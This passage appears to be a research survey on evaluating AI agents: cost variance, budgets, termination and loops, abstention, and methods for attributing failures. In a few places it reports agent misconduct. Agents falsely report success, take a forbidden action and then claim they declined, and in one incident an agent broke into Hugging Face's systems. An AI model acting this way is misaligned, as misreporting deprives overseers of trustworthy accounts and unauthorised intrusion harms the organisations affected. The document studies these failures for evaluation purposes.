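To set a sensible cap, a user needs to know roughly what a task will cost, but the cost varies a great deal between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. (Some evaluators score this spread as a separate measure.) One run per task is therefore a poor basis for estimating either cost or success rate.

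When the same model repeated the same task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited files more often in the more expensive runs.

Human estimates of difficulty only roughly predict how many tokens an agent will use. Experts estimated how long each repair would take a developer, and the rank correlation between those estimates and the tokens used was 0.32. Of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

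The agents did little better when Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the code and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated, especially for the text it would have to read. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much. Such estimates may be good enough to warn that a task looks expensive, but not to quote a price. Newer models may do better, since the predictions improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet.

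*TokenCast* (2026) instead forecasts the remaining token use during a run and updates the forecast as the agent works. This could warn users before a run reaches its cap, but it cannot help them decide whether to start one.

### Does it help to tell the agent its budget?

Agents that misjudge their spending might do better if they were told the limit. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 5,835 runs. In the main part of the experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to repair 136 short programs, with four runs per program under each condition. After each submission, the model was told how many hidden tests its program had passed and could try again. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and the harness blocked any call projected to exceed it.

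Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so Nabi and colleagues included a placebo, a sentence of similar length that said only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Solved | Tokens per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
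| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Telling agents about the cap did not help. Their solve rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than that of agents given the placebo (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower. A countdown after every turn and several other wordings made no clear difference either.

Announcing the budget beat saying nothing by 4.4 points, but the placebo beat saying nothing by 7.2. Without the placebo, the conclusion would have been the opposite, that announcing the budget helped. Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may have had its own effect.

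The cap itself had a much larger effect. Silently enforcing it lowered the share of solved runs by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved run to about a twelfth. A hidden safety limit stopped 136 of the 544 uncapped runs at about 40,000 tokens, and those runs used nearly all the tokens in the uncapped condition. A lower safety limit would therefore have made the saving look much smaller. On a separate set of 18 programs, the share of solved runs rose with the size of the cap, from 63.0% with room for one attempt to 70.8% with room for two and 82.4% with room for four.

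Liu and colleagues had earlier told web search agents after each step how many tool calls they had used and how many they had left. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The study had no placebo, and the message also included advice on how to use the budget, so the gain may not have come from the counts.

Both results may still be right. Nabi and colleagues gave their agent a very tight budget, measured in tokens, which a model can't easily count. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 calls to each tool, and in one of their tests an agent without the display stopped after about 14 searches on average, so adding the display mainly showed the agent how much of its budget was left. Neither experiment tested a current frontier model on a long task with a tight budget, the case companies would most want to know about.

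## Did the agent stop, and did it stop at the right time?

When a harness stops a run at a limit, the record shows only that the agent was still working at that point. It might have finished two steps later or never. Evaluators cannot observe non-termination directly, because they can only watch a run for a finite time.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 100 tasks with a cap of 50 steps, then lets the unfinished runs continue up to 200:

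| Cap | Stopped by themselves | Reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 70 | 30 |
| 200 steps | 88 | 12 |

Of the 30 runs that reached the first cap, 18 were slow but not stuck. Reporting that the agent "fails to terminate 30% of the time" would have grouped them with the other 12, which may be stuck. Some of those 12 might still finish at step 300.

Statisticians call such runs censored observations. The evaluator knows that a censored run would have lasted at least 50 steps, but not how long. If the 70 finished runs average 20 steps, counting the other 30 as exactly 50 steps gives a mean of 29. If the 18 slow runs would have averaged 100 steps, the true mean is at least 38. Leaving out the censored runs makes the estimate even worse, lowering it to 20. The median is safer because it stays correct as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the cap. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with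 Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) counts searches that ran out of budget as exactly 20 rounds long, which does little harm because they make up at most 4.7% of its searches.

Runs can also drop out at different times, for example when a service crashes. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical statistics, estimates the share of runs still working after step t as

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of runs still under observation just before step i, dᵢ is the number that stop by themselves at that step, and the product covers all steps up to t. Suppose 40 of 100 runs stop at step 20, a crash then removes 10, and 30 of the remaining 50 stop at step 40. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. Counting the lost runs as still working would give 30%, and counting them as finished would give 20%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for episodes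 of up to 20 steps. It assumes that the lost runs resemble the others. That is reasonable for a random crash, but not for runs that overflow the context window, because those have the longest histories.

### What to report about capped runs

A reader needs to know the limit on run length, the share of runs that reached it, and how far those runs had got. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports much of this for voice agents that guide a simulated pedestrian through a city. Of 450 conversations, 215 ended at the limit of twenty simulated minutes. In the version with background noise, 104 of the 110 failures hit the limit and six ended at a wrong destination. The paper therefore treats scores of zero as lower bounds.

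A run may end because of a limit other than the stated cap. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six agents up to 128 turns and 150 minutes per question on BrowseComp-Plus. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to answer in 0.7% of runs. Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer in 38.0%, mostly because its history had outgrown its context window. About 62% of Tongyi's unanswered runs, calculated from the published percentages, had found no gold documents. The rest had found at least one, so a shorter history might have been enough to let the agent answer.

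Raising the cap is the most direct way to separate slow runs from stuck ones. When *EpiBench* raised its cap on tool calls from 5 to 10, far fewer runs hit it and success rose. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed little, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The beginning of a run is a poor guide to how it will end. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested whether a model could predict from the first 20,000 tokens of coding runs which attempts at the same task would fail. Its average AUROC over 32,406 attempts was 0.50, which is chance. The model predicted failure rather than endless running, but a harness designed to stop hopeless runs early faces the same difficulty.

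### Six ways to stop badly

The label "reached the cap" covers several behaviours, and an agent can also go wrong by stopping on its own.

| Behaviour | On the bridge task | Test | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The agent keeps requesting the accounts and getting the same error | The same call with the same inputs returns the same result | A retry during a short outage, or a check on a job that is still running |
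| Loop with varied wording | The agent rephrases its search for the cost and gets the same pages | Searches return few new pages and meet no new requirement | A thorough search of a topic with few pages |
| Alternation between agents | A writer and a reviewer keep exchanging the same draft | The same handovers recur and the draft doesn't change | Real revision, which changes the draft each time |
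| Endless useful work | The agent has both facts but keeps collecting the bridge's history | Steps still add something, but the requirements were met much earlier | Checks that the agent needs before it can trust its answer |
| Stopping too early | The agent gives the year but not the cost, with six calls left | The agent ends the run with a requirement unmet and budget left | A task that can't be done, or a necessary question to the user |
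| Finishing without delivering | The agent ends with a plan for finding the facts | The agent ends the run and the required answer or file is missing | An answer saved where the checker didn't look |

A program can test for exact repetition and for alternation between agents from the trajectory alone. The other tests also need a list of what the task requires.

### Exact repetition

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat if both the call and its result match an earlier step. An agent that checks on a job and sees "40% done", then "60% done", is therefore not looping. But two checks that both return "still running" count as a loop, and so does rerunning a test that still passes after a change to the code.

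Simpler detectors compare only the calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that computes a fingerprint from each tool's name and inputs and looks for matches among the last 20 calls. It catches a stuck agent within three repetitions, but it can't tell whether a repeated status check returns a new result or the same one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also checking whether the agent's state has changed over the last few steps.

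Detectors that look only for consecutive repeats miss agents that return to an older step. The coding harness OpenHands, for example, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents often repeat an exact query from at least two searches earlier.

An agent is much more likely to repeat a call if it loses the record of it. Chen and colleagues took 300 shortened histories of the small model Qwen3-8B and either kept or removed the latest completed call in each. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. In full runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, 29.0% of runs contained a loop when the model had its whole history, compared with 57.3% when the harness summarised it.

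Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. But hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, and the results of training support that explanation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later got it out of a loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Removing loops reliably saves steps, but the agent solves more tasks only if it can use those steps well.

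A reminder may be enough to end some loops. When an agent repeats a call, the harness in *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic analysis, prompts it to summarise its work and finish. The reminder ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran to the cap.

### Loops with varied wording

An agent can avoid exact repetition by rephrasing its searches and still get mostly results it has already seen. *ITER* (2026) found that in 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch, all ten results of the first search were new, but from the eighth search onward an average of only 3.9 of ten were.

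Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, measure this as

novelty = results not seen before / all results of this search

If a search for the repair cost returns five pages and the agent has seen four of them, novelty, the share of pages that are new, is 0.2. A controller combines novelty with the similarity between successive queries, the similarity to the user's question, and the share of the question's criteria the agent has covered. It then lets the agent continue, redirects it, or makes it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller saved an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by an average of 3%.

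Low novelty doesn't prove further work is useless. Most of the seven agents in that study came close to their final accuracy after several rounds, but two kept improving gradually. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that stopping each agent after 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of its correct answers, and stopping after 40 would keep at least 97%. These are upper bounds because they assume an agent stopped early would give the same answer.

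### Loops built into the code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) search an agent's source code for loops that could run without limit, whereas loop detectors act during a run. These loops arise from the agent's logic combined with its framework, the library of ready-made parts used to build it. One assistant they examined called its model in a loop that ended only when the model returned a usable reply. If the reply was empty, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on retries. In other projects, no loop is visible in the code. The developer tells the framework to send tool results to the model and the model's requests to the tools, and the framework creates the loop.

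A limit on one part of a program doesn't necessarily make the whole program stop. If an inner agent is limited to ten turns but an outer loop can restart it indefinitely, the program may never end, even though every inner run stays within its limit.

Their scanner, IAL-Scan, works as follows:

1. It translates the code and the calls to eight common frameworks into one shared description of model calls, tool calls, saved state and limits.
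2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including connections that the framework makes.
3. It finds the cycles in the graph and keeps those that an agent can reach and that repeat costly calls or keep adding to the history. It drops ordinary loops, such as reading a list page by page.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.
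5. A language model reads the remaining cases and discards likely false alarms.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public repositories. The first four steps produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers read these independently and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. The six false alarms had a limit that was hard to see, such as a framework's default. Most of the confirmed loops were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) or conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

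The scan's precision is 68/74, or 91.9%. Its recall, the share of all such loops that it found, is unknown because nobody knows how many there are. Hou and colleagues looked for misses by giving 264 of the projects to a coding agent and to a plain language model, then reviewing the alerts that the scanner had not raised. They found seven more loops, so recall on those projects is at most 68/75, or 91%. But these were the projects where the scanner had already found candidates. The other 6,285 repositories had no comparable check, so the 47 affected projects are a minimum, not an estimate of how common the fault is.

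The count also depends on the language model in the last step. Three runs of the scan on the same projects found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. Reviewers confirmed a loop by seeing no effective limit in the code, not by watching the program run without stopping. The scan also can't find loops that depend on meaning, such as an agent that keeps rephrasing one search.

### Knowing that a source is useless

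An agent may fail to stop because it misjudges its results, or because it judges them correctly but carries on anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. The agents answered HotpotQA questions with a search tool and a budget of eight actions. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. Depending on the run, the tool failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three results, broke down from the third result onward, or never failed. Neither always giving up early nor never giving up was therefore a good strategy.

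After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, only in the copy, whether the result was useful or useless, so the question could not affect the original run. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

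An agent that stops late may seem to be responding to the evidence when it is only responding to the clock. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Δ is positive if a longer run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop, and zero if stopping depends only on how long the agent has been running. The researchers then tried several prompts and an enforced rule that only allows the agent to answer once it has judged five results in a row useless. Success is averaged over the six patterns of failure.

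| Condition | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-8B: Δ | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| May answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Memory allowed, budget stated | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Memory allowed, rule stated in the prompt | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Budget and price per call stated | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
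| Rule enforced by the harness | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

The enforced rule guarantees a positive Δ but not the gain in success, which also appeared on 300 new questions. Stating the budget raised success about as much for these two models, but the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget, those models roughly doubled their calls to a failing tool and answered no more questions correctly. Under the enforced rule, doubling the budget didn't change when agents answered.

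The harness may not need the agent's judgment, since a simple program that marked a result as useless if the result shared few words with the question did about as well. The threshold of five suits tools that recover after at most three failures. If a tool recovers more slowly, the rule can end the search just before the tool starts working. Stronger models may need the rule less. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, although it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. Its overall gain from the rule was too small to distinguish from chance.

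The scoring also counts a correct answer from memory as a success but gives no credit for admitting that the search failed. On the bridge task, an agent whose search tool is broken should stop searching too, but a cost recalled from memory would be an unsupported claim. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a harness with the opposite rule, letting an agent declare a task complete only if every required claim traces back to valid evidence in the record. On invented tasks with deliberate faults, the harness allowed none of 288 unsafe completions, while a simpler critic allowed 252.

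### Working on after the task is solved

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) saved the code after every step of software repair runs and tested each version afterwards, without telling the agent. If the code first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, the share of the run that comes after the solution is (S − F)/S. An agent that solves the task at step 30 and stops at step 50 spends 40% of the run after the solution. In successful runs by the two main models, the median share was 35% to 60%, depending on the model and benchmark. It was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

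Much of this extra work is reasonable. The agent can't see the benchmark's tests, and in about half or more of the extra steps it ran tests or other checks. Code that passes the benchmark's tests may still have faults that a maintainer would reject. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

Bi and colleagues use a narrower test, which flags an agent only if it continues after giving its final answer. That test would not flag most of the work that Cim and colleagues measured, because the agent did it before giving its final answer.

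### Stopping too early

Agents given hours to work often stop with most of that time left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 65.6% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved their score.

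To estimate how much an agent lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. Those runs gained an average of 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. In some of them, the agent may have continued because it had a promising idea left, which would exaggerate the loss. Whether stopping early was a mistake also depends on the value of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped earliest and gained the least from their budget, but the most per hour worked.

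Some runs end without producing any results. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds, without running any experiments. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents in simulated physical environments and found that, depending on the model, 65% to 88% of their false reports of success came before they had made any progress.

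### Continuing when the task cannot be done

Some tasks have no correct completion, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent can do what the user asks. The other has a single change that makes the request wrong or impossible, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradictory record. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

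Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, but they had different weaknesses. Gemini succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus succeeded on 76.5% and 79.0%. Scoring only the tasks they should have done would have put Gemini well ahead. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the difference in weaknesses is more informative than the ranking.

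Declining can also go wrong in more than one way. In the versions that called for it, the runs divided as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no forbidden action and clearly declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no forbidden action but never clearly declined | 17.8% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then said it had declined | 2.6% |

The second group did no damage but didn't give the user a clear explanation. The last group is small but the most dangerous. For example, an agent may cancel a flight, find that it can't book the replacement the user wanted, and only then report a problem.

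Agents coped best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when their sources contradicted each other. When the obstacle became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had already appeared in a tool result.

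## How is the cause of a failure found, and how far can the label be trusted?

An agent's mistake may not show until many steps later. To prevent the failure, a developer needs to know where it began. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed.

Suppose a town has two bridges that both closed for repairs, and a user asks what the town bridge's repair cost per month of closure. The run takes 20 steps, of which five matter:

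| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Searches for the repair cost of the railway bridge instead of the town bridge |
| 4 | Opens the railway bridge's accounts and reads €2.4 million |
| 9 | Finds, correctly, that the town bridge was closed for 20 months |
| 14 | Divides €2.4 million by 20 |
| 20 | Answers "€120,000 a month" |

The town bridge's repair cost €4.2 million, so the right answer is €210,000. The user sees the mistake only at step 20, and the division at step 14 is correct for the numbers the agent had. To test whether step 3 caused the failure, an evaluator keeps steps 1 and 2, replaces the search at step 3 with one for the town bridge, and lets the agent continue. If the new run ends with €210,000, that is evidence that step 3 was the cause.

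Step 14 might pass it too, since an agent that checked the name on the accounts before dividing could have gone back and searched again. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, settle such cases by taking the earliest step:

t* = min { t : the run succeeds after the action at step t is corrected }

The first definition also requires the step to be "erroneous". The agent's first step does not count as a mistake just because a different one might have led straight to the right accounts.

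### When the test breaks down

Some failures have no decisive error, because the run has several faults and correcting any one of them is not enough. For example, if the user also requires sources and this agent never cites any, the run still fails unless both the search and the citations are corrected. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by labelling one or more causes per run in its own collection of 50 telecommunications runs.

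Agents also recover from many of their errors. If an agent opens a dead link at step 6 and finds a working copy at step 7, step 6 was a mistake but did not cause the failure. Jiang and colleagues therefore give each suspicious step a role, such as the origin of an error, a step that passes it on, a step that exposes it, or an error the agent later corrected. In their example, only step 5 is the origin, where the agent assumes that a network setting is 40. It reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20, and the user then objects that the value in the configuration is 42.

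Chance causes a different problem. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20% of replays even when nobody corrects anything. An evaluator who tries one "correction" at each of the two sound steps before step 3 has a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of seeing at least one success, and would then blame the wrong step. A safer test repeats the replay with and without the correction:

effect = P(pass | step corrected) − P(pass | step unchanged)

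Explaining one failed run this way takes 400 replays if the run has 20 steps and each step gets ten replays of each kind. An evaluator also can't safely repeat some actions, such as paying a refund. Most methods therefore ask a language model to judge the existing record instead of replaying the run.

### Three ways to read a log

Many of these methods are tested on Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A program assembled the team for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58. The benchmark introduced three simple ways for an LLM judge to find the error:

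- **Whole log:** the judge reads everything at once and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- **Halving:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

For a log of 130 steps, the first approach takes one judgement, the second up to 130 and the third about eight.

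Deng and colleagues compared all three with their own method, DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2 as the judge throughout:

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step | Pro: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% | 27.7% |
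| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% | 41.0% |

A judge that reads the whole log usually picks a step near the error but seldom the exact one. That may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but not for a program that restarts the run from the chosen step.

Who&When has no category labels, so the last column comes from Who&When Pro, a larger successor from 2026. Who&When Pro inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails. The location of the error is known in advance, although the inserted error could occasionally be harmless and the run could fail for another reason. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of the 300 Pro runs tested but named the right category in only 41.0%. A chart of failure categories can therefore be unreliable even when the method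 used to make it is good at locating errors.

Step scores on Pro are high partly because its runs are short. Jin and colleagues found that picking a step at random was right 26% of the time on Pro's text runs, compared with 16% on Who&When's program-assembled teams and 6% on its hand-designed ones. Even the best methods struggle with long runs. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps.

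### Following an error through the run

Later steps often look worse than the step that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page. The agent spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover, which are much easier to notice than the click.

DeFA tries to avoid this trap by mapping how information moves between steps:

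1. It links each tool request to its result and each instruction to the work that followed.
2. It divides a long log into segments. The judge reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
3. The judge adds links where a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a number in a calculation.
4. It lists the steps that may have gone wrong, then traces where each error came from and what happened to it afterwards.
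5. It picks the step for which a correct alternative was available and would probably have saved the run.

In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, and another compared it with a second ranking at step 16. Step 19 reported that five films were on both lists, but the correct number was six. The map linked these three steps. The ranking from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so DeFA attributed the failure to the comparison at step 16, matching the human label.

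When Deng and colleagues hid the traced links from the judge at the final stage but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, and with the links the judge chose it in about 63% of those runs. The procedure took an average of 8.7 model calls per run.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do something similar without asking a judge. Their method, SOAP, gives each step an error score based on the internal activity of a language model as it processes the log. It then passes some of the score of later steps back to the earlier steps they drew on:

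final score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count.

### Judging a repair without running it

SIRCA comes closest to the counterfactual definition, but it imagines the replay. It starts from a user's complaint or, if there is none, from a description of how the task failed. It then maps the steps that could have led there, and a language model proposes up to four repairs. For each combination of up to three repairs, a program deletes the repaired steps from the map and calculates

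score = 0.50 × blocked + 0.35 × sufficiency + 0.15 × minimality − penalty

The deletion cuts some of the paths from the error to the complaint, and "blocked" is the share it cuts, weighted by the strength of each path. Sufficiency is the model's estimate of how fully the repair would solve the problem, and minimality rewards small changes. The penalty is 0.03 for each repair after the first. In the bridge run, correcting the search at step 3 would cut the only path to the wrong answer.

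This takes much less computation than 400 replays and is safe for tasks that involve refunds. But it doesn't test whether the agent would have succeeded after the repair, so a plausible mistake by the model goes unnoticed.

The table shows how often each method found the exact step on the two parts of Who&When. ReCast is a small model that Jin and colleagues trained to recognise decisive steps from a larger model's internal activity.

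| Method | Program-assembled teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Whole log, read by GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| SIRCA, with five different models | 39.7–51.6% | 22.4–31.0% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The last three differ too little to rank, especially since SOAP's figures come from only half of the runs. All of them still miss the step in most of the hand-designed team's runs.

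On the telecommunications runs, where a failure can have several causes, SIRCA found more of the labelled steps than a judge reading the whole log (36% against about 27%). It also raised more false alarms, and on average only 20% of the steps it named were correct.

### Searching the log again

When a log is very long, a judge may accept the first plausible explanation and leave much of the evidence unread. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, asked the judge three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. As a control, they asked it only to reconsider.

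One test set contains 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. People labelled the kind of fault behind each failure. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Opus improved only when it had to look for new evidence, while GPT-5.5 improved just as much when asked to reconsider its answer. Repeated searching made the judges worse on Who&When's short logs, where there was little left to find. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the repeated challenges led it to change correct answers.

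The extra search was particularly useful for finding faulty tests. Opus at first recognised only 5% of the failures caused by the benchmark, but one more turn raised this to 50% without any false alarms. A team that relied on the first answer would have blamed the agent or its harness for nearly all of these failures.

### Scoring steps without a reference path

Runs that pass have no decisive error, but their steps can still be wasteful or unfounded. Comparing them with a reference path is unfair if there are several good routes. TRACE, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares each run with its own accumulated evidence instead. After every tool call, it adds the tool, the input and the result to an evidence bank. An LLM judge then uses the bank to score three things:

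- **Efficiency:** the judge picks the smallest set of entries needed to reach the final answer. The score is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank, and only runs with a correct answer receive one.
- **Hallucination:** the judge checks whether the agent's written reasoning at each step follows from the evidence gathered before it. Facts the model remembers from training count as hallucinations even if they are true.
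- **Adaptivity:** after a tool fails, the judge checks whether the agent recognises the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

If an agent makes eight calls and the answer needs six of the results, its efficiency is 6/8 = 0.75. Six calls may not be the fewest possible, since another set of tools might have needed only three.

To find out whether the scores are accurate, Kim and colleagues took known-good runs from GTA, a benchmark of tasks with images and other files, and reordered their steps where the order didn't matter. They then inserted unnecessary calls, unfounded reasoning and failed tools, so they knew which steps were faulty. The table compares TRACE with a plain judge that reads the whole run:

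| Judge model | Efficiency: plain → TRACE | Hallucination: plain → TRACE | Adaptivity: plain → TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% → 94.6% | 89.7% → 95.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% → 94.2% | 94.4% → 95.4% | 98.0% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% → 70.5% | 89.6% → 93.8% | 79.0% → 85.3% |

The evidence bank helped most with efficiency. It also worked well on equally good runs that differed only in the order of their tool calls. On these, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.7% with TRACE and 77.3% with PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the one before.

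Inserted faults may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves, so accuracy could be lower on ordinary runs. TRACE's definition of adaptivity is also questionable for some tasks. In the earlier bridge run where the council's accounts timed out, TRACE could reward the agent for switching to a newspaper article that gave the wrong cost, and penalise it for trying the accounts again.

Kim and colleagues then scored ordinary runs on GTA. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had 52% to 53% accuracy, but their average adaptivity scores were 0.81, 0.63 and 0.80, respectively. The fractions for o3-mini suggest its score rests on as few as 22 tool failures, so the size of the gap between it and the other two models is uncertain.

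### Rules, judges and people

A fixed rule, an LLM judge and a person can all assign failure labels, but they work from different evidence:

| Labeller | What it can use | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whatever the harness records in a predictable form, such as calls, errors and token counts | Almost nothing per run | Identical on every repeat, but Roh and Han's two ways of recognising names had a kappa of only 0.63 |
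| LLM judge | The meaning of any text it reads, though it may not read everything | $1.59 to $2.22 per run for one reading of the long logs in a test by Raj and colleagues | A kappa of 0.62 with human labels for Hirsch and colleagues' citation errors |
| Person | The full record, the live system and expert knowledge | The highest, and it grows with the log | A kappa of 0.71 between two people on the same citation errors, but 0.44 on the causes of Khan's overruns |

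These kappas come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the labellers. They do show that people disagree too, particularly about causes. A sensible approach is to use rules to count calls and overruns, a judge to assess meaning, and people to check unclear cases and a sample of the judge's labels.

Even people may need several readings to find the cause of a failure. Raj and colleagues describe an investigation after an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

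### Agreement is not correctness

Jin and colleagues needed many labelled failures to train ReCast. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each name the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All judges agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
| People decided | 384 | 26% |

The first row counts only judges that returned a valid answer. Even so, the judges all agreed on barely half of the runs, and the labels they agreed on could still be wrong.

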